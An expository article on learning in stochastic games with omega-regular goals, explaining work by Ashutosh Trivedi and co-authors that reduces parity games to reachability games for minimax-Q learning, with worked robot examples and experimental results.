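# Ashutosh Trivedi and collaborators on learning in stochastic games with omega-regular goals

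## The problem: specifications, rewards and an opponent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. In formal methods, a branch of computer science, people write what a system must do in mathematical logic and then check that the system does it. Ashutosh Trivedi, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder, works on combining the two. He and his co-authors train learners on goals written in logic, and they automatically translate these goals into the rewards that an engineer would otherwise have to invent.

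The work began with a single learner, and two later papers extend it. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2020) adds an opponent. It was written by Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Sven Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak, who were based in Twente, Boulder and Liverpool. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Milad Kazemi, Perez, Somenzi, Sadegh Soudjani, Trivedi and Alvaro Velasquez, treats networks of components that learn separately, each relying on assumptions about its neighbours.

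Trivedi gives practical reasons for the programme. In the abstract of a 2019 talk for the University of Colorado Boulder's *Stats, Optimization, and Machine Learning Seminar*, he observes that non-experts often have to turn requirements into rewards under time pressure, and that doing this by hand is slow and error-prone. A logical formula gives a requirement one exact meaning, but a learning algorithm needs numerical rewards. The home page of Trivedi's group at the university, *Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence*, lists translating logical specifications into rewards among its research themes. The university's *Ashutosh Trivedi* page lists applications that include safety-critical physical systems and medical devices. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about rewards in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*.

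A sensible-looking reward can favor the wrong strategy. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a strategy that is certain to do the required thing every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 chance of doing it at every step and a 0.5 chance of never doing it. If the goal is to keep doing it forever, the first strategy is better. But a reward of one point each time favors the second, which averages 0.5 points a step against 0.1 for the first.

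More careful schemes also fail. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed deriving rewards directly from the acceptance condition of an automaton that monitors the goal. Hahn and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of four cells, where the agent must settle in either of two cells and never enter a third. The agent is certain to succeed if it moves once and then stays where it lands. But the 2014 scheme has a separate reward for each acceptable cell, and someone must choose one in advance. If a move is equally likely to go either way, the agent has at most a 2/3 chance of settling in the chosen cell.

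A formula can be exact and still fail to express what the designer wants. For example, a robot whose only requirement is to recharge forever can meet it by never leaving the charger. The translation prevents mistakes in turning the requirement into a reward, but it can't correct a requirement that was wrong to begin with.

### Two robots and a charger

Take a delivery robot that must return to a charger again and again, forever. The charger is behind a door off a hall, and a second robot can park in front of the door. Each time play reaches the hall, the second robot either blocks the door or leaves it clear. If the door is clear, the first robot drives in, recharges and comes back to the hall. If the second robot blocks it, the first robot has three options:

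- wait, which returns play to the hall;
- cut through a loading bay, which always leads to the charger;
- take a ramp, which leads with probability 0.9 to an annex where it can recharge forever and the second robot cannot follow, and with probability 0.1 to the bottom of a stairwell, where it stays.

This is a *stochastic game*. It has finitely many states, and each state belongs to one of two players, Max or Min. The owner of the current state picks an action, and the next state is then random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Here the first robot is Max and the second is Min. If Min has only one action in each of its states, the game is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model for a single learner. Replacing the second robot with a trolley that rolls in front of the door at random, half the time, would turn the example into an MDP.

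A *run* is an infinite sequence of states and actions, and an *omega-regular objective* is a condition on runs that a finite automaton can check. For example, the first robot may have to recharge again and again and eventually stay out of the loading bay for good. A *parity objective* expresses this by assigning a number, the *priority*, to each state-action pair. Max wins a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is odd, and Min wins if it is even. Here recharging has priority 1, cutting through the bay has priority 2 and everything else has priority 0. If the robot cuts through the bay five times and then keeps recharging forever without entering it again, the highest recurring priority is 1 and Max wins. If it keeps cutting through the bay forever, the highest is 2 and Min wins. If it only waits, the highest is 0 and Min also wins.

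Every omega-regular objective can be put in this form by combining the game with a deterministic automaton whose state records what matters about the past. If the only priorities are 0 and 1, the condition is a *Büchi objective*, which requires doing a certain thing infinitely often.

A strategy may depend on the whole history of play and may involve coin tosses. A *positional strategy* instead picks one fixed action in each state. Once both players have fixed positional strategies, the game is a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a *recurrent class*, a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. The winner depends only on the highest priority in that class.

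In the example only two states offer a real choice, so there are six pairs of positional strategies. Starting from the hall, Max wins with these probabilities:

| First robot, when blocked | Second robot always blocks | Second robot always clears |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the loading bay | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the ramp | 0.9 | 1 |

The *value* of a state is the highest probability of winning that Max can guarantee whatever Min does. Neither waiting nor the loading bay guarantees Max any chance of winning, but the ramp guarantees a probability of 0.9. Min can hold Max to 0.9 by always blocking, so the value of the hall is 0.9.

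The table can ignore strategies with memory or randomness because both players of a stochastic parity game have optimal positional strategies. Hahn and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work by Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou also state it in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), but under the opposite convention, where the lowest recurring priority counts and Max wants it to be even. The theorem also covers *reachability games*, in which Max wins by reaching an accepting sink and loses by reaching a rejecting one. A *sink* is a state with no way out.

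Much of the later argument depends on this. A finite game has finitely many positional strategies, so a proof can consider pairs of strategies, one for each player, and study the Markov chain that each pair produces. Finiteness also means there is a gap in value between the best strategy and the next best, and a small enough error in the estimated probabilities cannot close it. A learner can also store an optimal strategy as a table with one action per state.

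Replacing the second robot with the trolley changes the best choice from the ramp to waiting. The door always comes free eventually, so waiting wins with probability 1, while the ramp still wins with probability 0.9. A robot trained beside the trolley would learn to wait, and would then win with probability 0 against a rival that always blocks the door.

*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) reports a similar result for players trained on a small soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. A player trained by ordinary one-agent Q-learning against a random opponent won 99.4% of its games against that opponent and 26.1% against a simple hand-built one. When Littman froze the player and trained a challenger to beat it, the frozen player won no games. This was partly because both players move at once, which allows a perfect defence against a predictable attacker.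 Turn-based games avoid that problem but share the more basic one that good results against one opponent don't guarantee good results against another.

### Minimax-Q

If the transition probabilities were known, standard algorithms could compute the value directly, but a learner does not know them. *Model-based* learning estimates them from experience and then solves the estimated game. *Model-free* learning learns a strategy directly from sampled play, which can save a lot of memory. Chang and Bansal (2026) note in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that, in the one-agent case, a model needs an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, while a model-free table needs one per state-action pair. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, that means up to 4 million entries compared with 4,000.

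Littman's remedy for the opponent was *minimax-Q*, a version of Q-learning for two players. In turn-based games it takes a simple form, which Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, analysed. The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its current estimate of how good that action is for Max. After taking a in s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it updates the entry:

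Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · V(s′))

Here V(s′) is the largest entry at s′ if s′ belongs to Max and the smallest if it belongs to Min. The learning rate α sets how far the new sample moves the old estimate, and the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. Suppose the entry for the ramp is 0.5, α is 0.1, γ is 1 and reaching the annex is worth 1. A safe crossing moves the entry to 0.55, and a fall moves it to 0.45. When the first robot drives from the charger back to the hall, the update uses the smaller of the hall's two entries, because the second robot chooses there.

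In the 2020 experiments, Hahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting sink of a reachability game and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Each entry is therefore an estimate of the probability that Max wins.

The entries converge to the true values with probability 1 under conditions that Littman and Szepesvári set out. Rewards must have finite variance, as any bounded reward does. The learner must try every state-action pair infinitely often. For each pair, the learning rates must sum to infinity and their squares must sum to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit to a pair satisfies this, because the steps are large enough in total to correct any bad starting guess and shrink fast enough for the noise to average out.

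One more condition, which causes most of the difficulty, is that either γ is below 1 or every pair of strategies ends play with probability 1.

The robots' game shows what goes wrong when the learner applies the rule directly with γ = 1. Suppose it counts the annex as 1 and the stairwell as 0, and starts every other entry at 1. The ramp's entry falls to 0.9, the correct value. The entry for waiting copies its value from the hall, and the hall's entries copy theirs from the states that follow, which are all still at 1, so none of these entries ever falls. The learner therefore comes to prefer waiting, even though the door may never open.

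Discounting would restore convergence, but it changes the goal. With γ = 0.99, reaching the target with certainty after 20 steps is worth about 0.82, while a 0.9 chance of reaching it after one step is worth about 0.89, so the learner chooses the riskier option. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues that no translation from reachability to discounted rewards preserves optimal strategies, or even near-optimal ones. Using minimax-Q for a parity objective therefore requires a game that ends with probability 1 and still has the right winners.

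### The one-agent result of 2019

The group already had such a construction for a single learner. Hahn and colleagues presented it at the TACAS conference in April 2019. It starts from an MDP with a Büchi objective, where the agent aims to take certain *accepting* transitions infinitely often, and adds a sink. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to the sink with a small probability ε and otherwise continues as before. The new objective is to reach the sink.

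An agent following a fixed positional strategy eventually settles in a recurrent class, unless it jumps to the sink first. If the class contains an accepting transition, the agent takes it infinitely often and so jumps to the sink with probability 1. If the class contains none, the agent never jumps from there. The only error comes from jumps at accepting transitions on the way to a class that has none. If the agent takes f accepting transitions on average before it settles, these jumps add at most ε · f to the probability of success.

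So for small enough ε, the best strategy for reaching the sink is also the best for the original objective. How small ε must be depends on f and on the gap in success probability between the best positional strategy and the next best. If they succeed with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90, and f is never more than 2, any ε below 0.025 works. Both the gap and f depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know, so Chang and Bansal object that nobody can certify a choice of ε in advance. The objection is correct, but it matters less when some strategy succeeds with certainty, because every ε between 0 and 1 then works in principle.

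Even in that case, ε must be chosen carefully in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 models of 3 to 122 states, and a model checker with full access to each model confirmed the learned probabilities. In one model the agent chooses between two long chains of states. The first has many accepting transitions but gives the agent no chance of success, while the second has none until its end, where the agent can take them forever. With large ε, Q-learning rated the chains equally good after 20,000 episodes. Its estimate for the first chain fell to the true value of 0 only at ε = 0.0001. But with small values the agent reaches the sink late, so learning needs long episodes, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*.

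The construction fails against an opponent because of its automaton. To express every omega-regular objective with accepting transitions alone, the group used automata that guess how the run will continue, and the learner makes the guess. This is harmless in an MDP because chance does not react to guesses, but in a game Min can. Suppose the goal is that the second robot either stops blocking the door for good or blocks it again and again. One of the two must happen, so Max cannot lose. But if the automaton has to guess which, the second robot can wait for the guess and then do the opposite, and the automaton rejects a run that meets the goal.

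Deterministic automata involve no guessing, but they need more priorities than 0 and 1, and a single winning sink then gives wrong results. For example, a robot that forever recharges by way of the loading bay would eventually jump to that sink, even though it has lost. The 2020 paper addressed how to arrange the jumps, without knowing the transition probabilities, so that a recurring 2 takes precedence over a recurring 1 and the strategy Max learns works against any strategy Min uses.

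## Turning a parity game into a reachability game

The 2020 construction keeps every state and action of the parity game and adds two sinks, one accepting and one rejecting. The priorities run from 0 to k − 1, and ε is a parameter between 0 and 1. Whenever a player makes a move of priority i, the game jumps to a sink with probability ε^(k−i). It jumps to the accepting sink if i is odd and to the rejecting sink if i is even. Otherwise, play continues as in the original game.

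The robots' game has three priorities, so k = 3. At ε = 0.1, cutting through the loading bay (priority 2) leads to the rejecting sink with probability 0.1, recharging (priority 1) leads to the accepting sink with probability 0.01, and every other move (priority 0) leads to the rejecting sink with probability 0.001. Suppose the second robot always blocks the door. If the first robot waits forever, all moves have priority 0 and the game ends in the rejecting sink after 1,000 moves on average. If it always uses the bay, it reaches the accepting sink with probability about 0.08. If it uses the ramp, that probability is about 0.90. The corresponding winning probabilities in the original game are 0, 0 and 0.9, so the ramp is the best choice in both games, even with this rather large ε.

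### Why higher priorities get larger jumps

The highest recurring priority decides a parity game, however rarely it recurs. Suppose the first robot recharges 50 times for every trip through the bay. It loses because priority 2 keeps recurring. If all jumps had the same probability, the odds would be about 50 to 1 that the game ended in the accepting sink, which is wrong for a losing robot. The construction changes these odds to roughly 50ε² to ε, or 50ε to 1. At ε = 0.1 they still favour the wrong sink by 5 to 1, but at ε = 0.001 they are 1 to 20. No fixed ratio between the jump probabilities would work in every game, since another robot might recharge a million times per trip. In the construction, the ratio between the jump probabilities of neighbouring priorities is ε itself, so a small enough ε outweighs any difference in frequency.

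A fixed ratio is enough when nothing in the game is random. Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011), in *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games*, used the same two sinks for that case. Once both players have chosen positional strategies, a game without chance follows a path into a cycle and passes each state of the cycle exactly once per round, so no priority on the cycle can be much rarer than another. Chatterjee and Fijalkow require all the jump probabilities to add up to at most 1/6. They also require that, for each state, the jump probabilities of all less dominant states favouring the other player add up to at most two thirds of that state's own. The winner of the parity game then has at least an even chance of reaching their winning sink, which is enough to identify the winner because the value of a parity game without chance is always 0 or 1. In a stochastic game, a state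 may recur very rarely and the value can be anything from 0 to 1. Berthon and colleagues point out that the 2011 probabilities are too large for stochastic games.

### What the learner needs to see

To run the construction, a training program only needs to know the priority i of the current move. After each move, it ends the episode with probability ε^(k−i), giving a reward of 1 if i is odd and 0 if i is even. Otherwise it passes the next state to the learner unchanged. The original transition probabilities all shrink by the same factor, so the program doesn't need to know them. Hahn and colleagues note that older translations of stochastic parity games into games with numerical payoffs did require the transition probabilities.

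The sinks also fix a problem with one-step updates. In the robots' game, the annex and the stairwell each lead only back to themselves, so without sinks the update rule sets each value equal to itself, and both stay wherever the learner starts them. The correct values are 1 for the annex and 0 for the stairwell. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, explain that the true values of a parity game satisfy the one-step equations but are in general neither the smallest nor the largest solution. Their algorithm, the first value iteration for these games, handles this by repeatedly working out where each player is certain to win if both restrict themselves to the actions that currently look best, which requires a known model.

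In the reduced game, every move in the annex has a small chance of reaching the accepting sink, and every move in the stairwell has a small chance of reaching the rejecting sink. This fixes the annex's value at 1 and the stairwell's at 0. The entry for waiting, which stayed at 1 under the plain rule, now falls slightly with each trip round the loop.

### A chain with two states

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the effect of ε on a Markov chain with two states, A and B. The move from A has priority 2, and the move from B has priority 1. Suppose that from either state the chain is equally likely to go to A or B next. Both priorities then recur forever, and the higher one is even, so Min wins with probability 1.

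With k = 3, the move from A jumps to the rejecting sink with probability ε, and the move from B jumps to the accepting sink, the wrong one, with probability ε². Let a and b be the probabilities of ending in the wrong sink from A and from B, and let m be their average. Then:

a = (1 − ε) · m

b = ε² + (1 − ε²) · m

Averaging the two equations gives m = ε/(1 + ε), so a = ε(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) and b = ε. At ε = 0.1 the errors are 0.082 from A and 0.1 from B. At ε = 0.01 they are 0.0098 and 0.01.

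The smaller error comes with longer runs. Averaged over the two starting states, each move ends the run with probability (ε + ε²)/2, so the mean length is 2/(ε + ε²) moves. That is about 18 moves at ε = 0.1 and 198 at ε = 0.01.

If the chain visits the priorities unevenly, ε must be smaller before the right sink becomes the more likely one. For example, if B leads back to itself 99 times in 100, the chain spends most of its time on priority 1, and the probability of ending in the wrong sink from A is 0.69 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.01 and 0.05 at ε = 0.001.

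### The proof

The general argument begins by showing that the reduced game stops with probability 1. On every move, play jumps with probability at least ε^k, so it continues through n moves with probability at most (1 − ε^k)^n, which goes to 0 as n grows. This holds for all strategies, including those that use memory or randomness. Stopping under all strategies is also the condition under which minimax-Q converges without discounting.

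Suppose each player follows a fixed positional strategy and play has entered a recurrent class. If ε is small, play goes round the class many times before it jumps, so each state gets its long-run share of the visits. The odds of reaching the accepting sink rather than the rejecting one are the sum of each odd-priority state's share times its jump probability, divided by the same sum for the even-priority states. The highest priority has the lowest power of ε in its jump probability, so the sum that contains it dominates the other as ε shrinks. Hahn and colleagues make this precise with a matrix that lists the expected number of visits to each state. As ε goes to 0, the ratio between the largest and smallest entries in a row stays bounded, so the visit counts can change the odds only by a constant factor, while the powers of ε change them without limit.

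Play may also jump to the wrong sink before it reaches a recurrent class. As in the 2019 construction, the chance of this is at most ε · f, but f is now the average number of all moves made before play reaches a recurrent class, because any move can jump to a sink.

Hahn and colleagues state ε · f as a bound on the whole difference between the winning probabilities in the two games. This isn't quite right for a given ε, because it leaves out the error inside the recurrent class. For example, if we add a starting state to the unevenly mixing chain above that leads to B in one move of priority 0, the error at ε = 0.1 is about 0.85, while ε · f is only 0.1. The theorem still holds, because it only requires both errors to vanish as ε goes to 0.

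For every pair of positional strategies, the winning probability in the reduced game approaches the one in the original game as ε approaches 0. So if one of Max's strategies guarantees a higher winning probability than another in the original game, it also does so in the reduced game once ε is small enough. Since there are finitely many positional strategies, a single threshold works for all these comparisons. For any ε below it, a positional strategy that is optimal in the reduced game, for either player, is also optimal in the original. The values of the states also converge to their original values. The theorem does not specify how small ε must be.

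A strategy that is optimal in the original game may not be optimal in the reduced game. For example, two routes to the annex may be equally good in the original game, but the shorter one is better in the reduced game because it gives the play fewer chances to jump to the rejecting sink. This is harmless because the learner needs only one optimal strategy.

### Guessing in front of an opponent

So far the priorities have been given, but when the goal is a logical formula, they come from an automaton. The example of the blocked door showed that Min can exploit an automaton that guesses. Such an automaton is called *nondeterministic*, and it accepts a run if some series of guesses leads to acceptance.

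Kupferman, in *Playing Games on Automata*, shows that the trouble can arise even when the guess has nothing to do with the goal. In each round the opponent picks a bit and the player answers with a bit. The player must copy the opponent in the first round and answer 1 in the second, which is easy. Suppose the automaton guesses the opponent's second bit at the end of the first round, and rejects if the guess is wrong. For every sequence of bits that meets the goal, some guess leads to acceptance, but the player can no longer win, because the opponent can pick the other bit after the guess. A player who can win on the guessing automaton can therefore win the real game, but may be able to win the real game even without a winning strategy on the automaton.

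Replacing the opponent with a fair coin would make the guess right half the time, which is still the wrong answer. The 2019 method for single learners avoided this problem with automata that let the learner delay the guess until play has settled into a recurrent class, when the agent's strategy and the transition probabilities determine what will recur. Delaying doesn't help against an opponent, who can play differently after the guess, however late it comes.

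Some nondeterministic automata are still safe to use. In *Solving Games without Determinization*, Henzinger and Piterman (2006) call an automaton *good for games* if its choices can be made by a rule based only on the past that produces an accepting run on every sequence the automaton should accept. Deterministic automata qualify trivially because they have no choices. Hahn and colleagues use deterministic parity automata but mention, citing Henzinger and Piterman, that similarly powerful automata would also work.

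Making an automaton deterministic can make it much larger. According to Henzinger and Piterman, the best general construction then available turned a Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic parity automaton with up to n^(2n+2) states and 2n priorities. For n = 4, that is about a million states and 8 priorities. Each extra priority multiplies the probability of the rarest jump by another factor of ε. Henzinger and Piterman's own construction is simpler, but its bound for n = 4 is also about a million states, and it needs about the same number of priorities.

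Prakash (2025), in *History-Deterministic Parity Automata*, uses the newer name, history-determinism, for the same property and notes that automata with this property can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones. Prakash also proves that, for a fixed number of priorities, a program can check in polynomial time whether a parity automaton has the property.

### The priority tracker

If only priority 0 recurs, the general reduction takes an average of 1/ε^k moves to reach a sink, or a million moves for six priorities and ε = 0.1. Hahn and colleagues therefore give a second construction, which uses only the first power of ε, for MDPs in which the single agent is Max. A small device called the *priority tracker* runs alongside the MDP and changes state with each move. It has a start state, an accepting sink and one state for each pair of priorities ({0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on).

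- From the start state, the tracker moves with probability ε to the state for the pair that contains the current priority. Otherwise it stays where it is.
- In the state for a pair, the odd priority of that pair sends the tracker to the accepting sink with probability ε. Any priority above the pair sends it straight to the state for the higher pair. On everything else it stays where it is.

If ε is small, the tracker is probably still in its start state when the agent settles into a recurrent class. The tracker then leaves that state, moves up to the pair containing the highest recurring priority, and stays there. If that priority is odd, it keeps occurring until the tracker reaches the sink. If it is even, the pair's odd priority never occurs, so the tracker never reaches the sink.

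This fails when Min makes the choices. Hahn and colleagues give an example with two states, both controlled by Min. In the first state, Min can either stay, with priority 3, or move to the second state, with priority 2. The second state leads only back to itself, with priority 1. Min cannot win, because the highest recurring priority is 3 if Min stays forever and 1 if Min leaves, and both are odd.

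With the tracker added, Min can stay in the first state, repeating priority 3, until the tracker reaches the state for {2, 3}. Each move sends it there with probability ε, so it eventually arrives. Min then leaves at once. The move out has priority 2 and every later move has priority 1, and the tracker stays put on both. Priority 3 never comes up again, so the tracker never reaches the accepting sink and Max loses with probability 1, however small ε is.

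The general reduction handles the same game correctly. There are four priorities, so staying leads to the accepting sink with probability ε, and leaving leads to the rejecting sink with probability ε². Min's best plan is to leave immediately, which wins with probability ε², or 0.01 at ε = 0.1. The probability of a jump depends only on the current move, so Min has no record of the past to exploit. The tracker does keep a record, and its leaving the start state amounts to a random guess that play has settled. Min has a reason to spoil that guess, while a single agent playing as Max does not.

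Where there is no opponent, the tracker can save a lot of time. Hahn and colleagues compared three methods on five MDPs, using Q-learning each time. They tuned the settings of each method separately for speed, on condition that a model checker confirmed the learned strategy as optimal and that the estimated probability of success came within 10% of the true one. The times are in seconds:

| Model | Priorities | 2019 method | General reduction | Priority tracker |
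|---|---|---|---|---|
| deferred | 1, 2 | 3.63 | 2.73 | 0.52 |
| trafficNtk | 0, 1, 2 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| chocolates | 1, 2 | 1,523.89 | 13.21 | 8.14 |
| shoot1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.36 | over 2,000 | 33.26 |
| agridGR2 | 0 to 5 | 25.59 | 58.26 | 13.97 |

The 2019 method did worst on chocolates because its automaton gives the learner many opportunities to guess too early, while the two newer methods require no guessing. The learner has to discover that it should wait, which it rarely does while exploring at random. The automaton also makes the problem larger, with 7,168 states compared with 1,034 for the parity version.

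On shoot1 all three methods found an optimal strategy fairly easily. Most of the 2,000 seconds went into meeting the 10% condition, because the general reduction and the tracker both needed a very small ε before their estimates were accurate enough. On agridGR2 the six priorities slowed the general reduction, and the tracker, which avoids the higher powers of ε, was about four times as fast.

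## What the guarantee promises against an adversary

The theorem about small ε and the convergence of minimax-Q together guarantee that Max's learned strategy wins with probability at least the value of the game, whatever Min does, provided that ε is below the game's threshold and minimax-Q has converged. In the robots' game, the first robot learns to take the ramp when it finds the door blocked. It then wins with probability at least 0.9 against any second robot that can only block the door or leave it clear. This holds even if the second robot uses memory, tosses coins or knows the first robot's strategy in advance.

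The guarantee covers only the moves that Min has in the game. If the second robot can also follow the first into the annex and park on the charger, taking the ramp guarantees nothing. Hahn and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed. If ice later makes the ramp safe only 60% of the time, the guaranteed 0.9 falls to 0.6. Both players must also see the current state. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020) state this assumption for a similar method in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*. A robot that cannot see whether the door is blocked is playing a game of partial information, and its best strategy may need memory or randomness.

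Preparing for the worst is also a disadvantage when the opponent is harmless. With the randomly rolling trolley, for example, the first robot would do better to wait.

### How small ε must be

Suppose a game has only the priorities 0 and 1, so k = 2, and Max must choose between two routes to a place where priority 1 recurs forever. Route A takes 20 moves of priority 0 and always arrives. Route B takes one move of priority 0 and arrives with probability 0.9, but otherwise ends in a trap where only priority 0 recurs. Route A is better because it wins with probability 1.

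In the reduced game, each move of priority 0 jumps to the rejecting sink with probability ε². Route A therefore wins with probability (1 − ε²)^20 and route B with probability 0.9 · (1 − ε²):

| ε | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.891 |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.898 |

At ε = 0.1 the learner chooses the wrong route, and more training won't help, because its estimates are already correct for the reduced game. It chooses the right route only when ε is below about 0.074. If route A took 2,000 moves, that threshold would be about 0.007. A learner without the route lengths cannot determine whether its ε is small enough.

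Berthon and colleagues point out that the 2020 reduction is "only proven correct in the limit", and they work out explicit jump probabilities for a very similar construction. Let n be the number of states (counting each chance event as a state), δ the smallest transition probability above zero, and M the largest denominator when the probabilities are written as fractions. It is then enough for the largest jump probability to be at most

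δ^n / (8 · (n!)² · M^(2n²))

and for each lower-ranking priority to have a jump probability smaller by a similar factor. For six states and half-half chances, the largest jump probability must be at most about 8 × 10^-31. At a billion moves a second, a learner would wait some 40 trillion years for one such jump.

Most of this comes from the gap between strategies' winning probabilities. In a game of this size, every winning probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most n! · M^(n²), so two different ones could differ by as little as about 4 × 10^-28. The formula keeps the error below even that gap, although the gap in the two-route example is 0.1. The factor δ^n accounts for play that keeps returning to the start before it reaches a recurrent class.

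The values that worked in practice are far larger. Hahn and colleagues used values of ε between 0.003 and 0.1 in their experiments on games, and learned an optimal strategy for a game with six states (not counting chance events) at ε = 0.04. Berthon and colleagues doubt that their own values are usable, and they did not look for the largest ones that would suffice. Computing their bound also requires δ and M, which a model-free learner doesn't have, so in practice the user has to guess ε.

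### Games with many priorities

A small ε causes the most difficulty when there are many priorities. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021) aimed to reduce this difficulty in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*.

They begin by replacing the sinks with rewards and discounts. At a state of priority i, all later rewards are multiplied by 1 − ε^(k−i), and if i is odd the learner also receives a reward of ε^(k−i). On average this has the same effect as ending the episode with probability ε^(k−i), but the learner doesn't have to wait for a rare jump. But with seven priorities and ε = 0.01, the discount factor for priority 0 is 1 − 10^-14, which makes learning extremely slow.

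Their main remedy, *lazy color generation*, uses several copies of the game, called levels. Level m has only the priorities 0 to m − 1 and treats any higher priority as m − 1. Play starts at level 1 and never moves down a level. Whenever it reaches a priority too high for its level, it moves with a small probability to the level where that priority is the highest.

A high priority that occurs only a few times will probably not change the level, but one that recurs forever certainly will. If only priorities 0 and 1 recur, play can settle at level 2, where the discount factor for priority 0 is 0.9999 at ε = 0.01. The probability of moving up must shrink more slowly than ε, so that play leaves an unsuitable level before the discounts there distort the return much. Bozkurt and colleagues set this probability to the square root of ε.

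Min can see the level, as Min could see the priority tracker's state. But unlike the tracker, each level has separate rewards and discounts for all the lower priorities, so a run that settles on priority 1 still counts as a win for Max.

Bozkurt and colleagues also propose a faster approximation with only three discount factors. Max picks one odd priority as its target, and the program relabels that priority as 1, everything below it as 0 and everything above it as 2. Max may later switch to a higher target but not to a lower one. Because Min can see the choice and react, this brings back the problem of guessing in front of an opponent. For small ε, the values Max learns are therefore only a lower bound on the true winning probability.

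Bozkurt and colleagues compared their methods with the 2020 construction on grids where an adversary can push a robot sideways. In one task, the robot must always avoid danger zones and either settle in a workspace while it keeps charging and monitoring a region, or stay at a charger. The automaton for this task has five priorities. The researchers report that lazy color generation and the three-color approximation both outperformed the 2020 method.

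### The experiments on 14 games

Hahn and colleagues tested the general reduction on 14 games with minimax-Q. After each run, they fixed Max's learned strategy and used the model checker for stochastic parity games in Mungojerrie, the group's own tool, to compute how often the strategy wins against Min's best reply. This is a much stronger test than playing the strategy against a few sample opponents.

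The table shows six of the games. "Estimate" is the learner's value for the winning probability, and "verified" is the model checker's. Estimates, verified probabilities and times are averages of three runs.

| Game | States | ε | True value | Estimate | Verified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harding | 6 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 2.88 |
| randomME | 30 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 4.43 |
| coprobSafeP | 150 | 0.03 | 13/15 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 13.57 |
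| penney | 1,745 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| difference | 99,241 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 12.23 |
| robots | 45,784 | 0.003 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1,031.29 |

In *difference*, Max chooses digits and Min places them in two two-digit numbers. Max wins if the first number exceeds the second by at least 40. The estimate was 0.08 too low, but the strategy was optimal. In *robots*, where two robots move around a grid, the estimate of 1 was exactly right, but the strategy secured only 0.94. Someone without a model would have seen only the estimate and had no sign that the strategy fell short. The 0.94 is an average over three runs, so one run may have gone badly or all three may have fallen a little short.

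In 12 of the 14 games, the verified probability matched the true value. One of these matches is uninformative because the robber can always escape in that game of cops and robbers, so the true value is 0 and every strategy for the cop is optimal. Twelve of the 14 games have only the priorities 0 and 1. Only the other two, *harding* and *randomME*, test whether the construction ranks three priorities correctly against an opponent, and neither has more than 30 states.

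The model checker needs the full model, which a user of model-free learning doesn't have. Hahn and colleagues also tuned ε and the other settings separately for each game. The experiments therefore show that suitable settings exist for these games, but not that a user could find them for an unknown game.

### Opponents that resist during training

Minimax-Q needs data on both Max's and Min's actions. This is usually easy to get, because the training program plays both sides. In their 2021 experiments, for example, Bozkurt and colleagues had both the controller and the adversary choose random actions half the time, so that each would keep looking for better replies to the other. Bozkurt and colleagues explained in 2020 that the players can behave in any way during training, provided they try every action in every state infinitely often.

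A real rival need not help the first robot learn. If the second robot leaves the door clear throughout training, the first robot never finds it blocked and learns nothing about the ramp. The second robot can then start blocking the door after training ends.

In *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) use the same idea to show that no algorithm can learn against a resisting opponent in general. They take any reachability game that starts in one of Min's states and give Min an extra first move that leads straight to Max's target. Min would never use this move when playing to win. But if Min uses it in every training game, Max wins every time and never sees the rest of the game, so no amount of training helps.

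The argument assumes that Min doesn't mind losing during training. It would be weaker if those games counted, since Max wins all of them. But it applies to a rival that can accept losing test games in order to win later, which is a realistic worry in security.

Asadi and colleagues therefore ask what is possible if both players cooperate while learning. They aim for a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a stated number of samples, both players have near-optimal strategies with high probability.

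Even for a single learner, a guarantee that relies on a finite number of samples is impossible without some prior knowledge. Suppose a robot can either take an action that wins with probability 0.5 or enter a waiting room. In one version of the world, the waiting room has a door to the target that opens with probability one in a billion at each step, so waiting wins with certainty. In another version, the door never opens. After a million steps in the waiting room, the robot has only a 0.1% chance of having seen the door open, so it can hardly tell the two versions apart. For any number of samples the guarantee allows, the probability of the door opening could be so low that the robot would be unlikely to see it happen.

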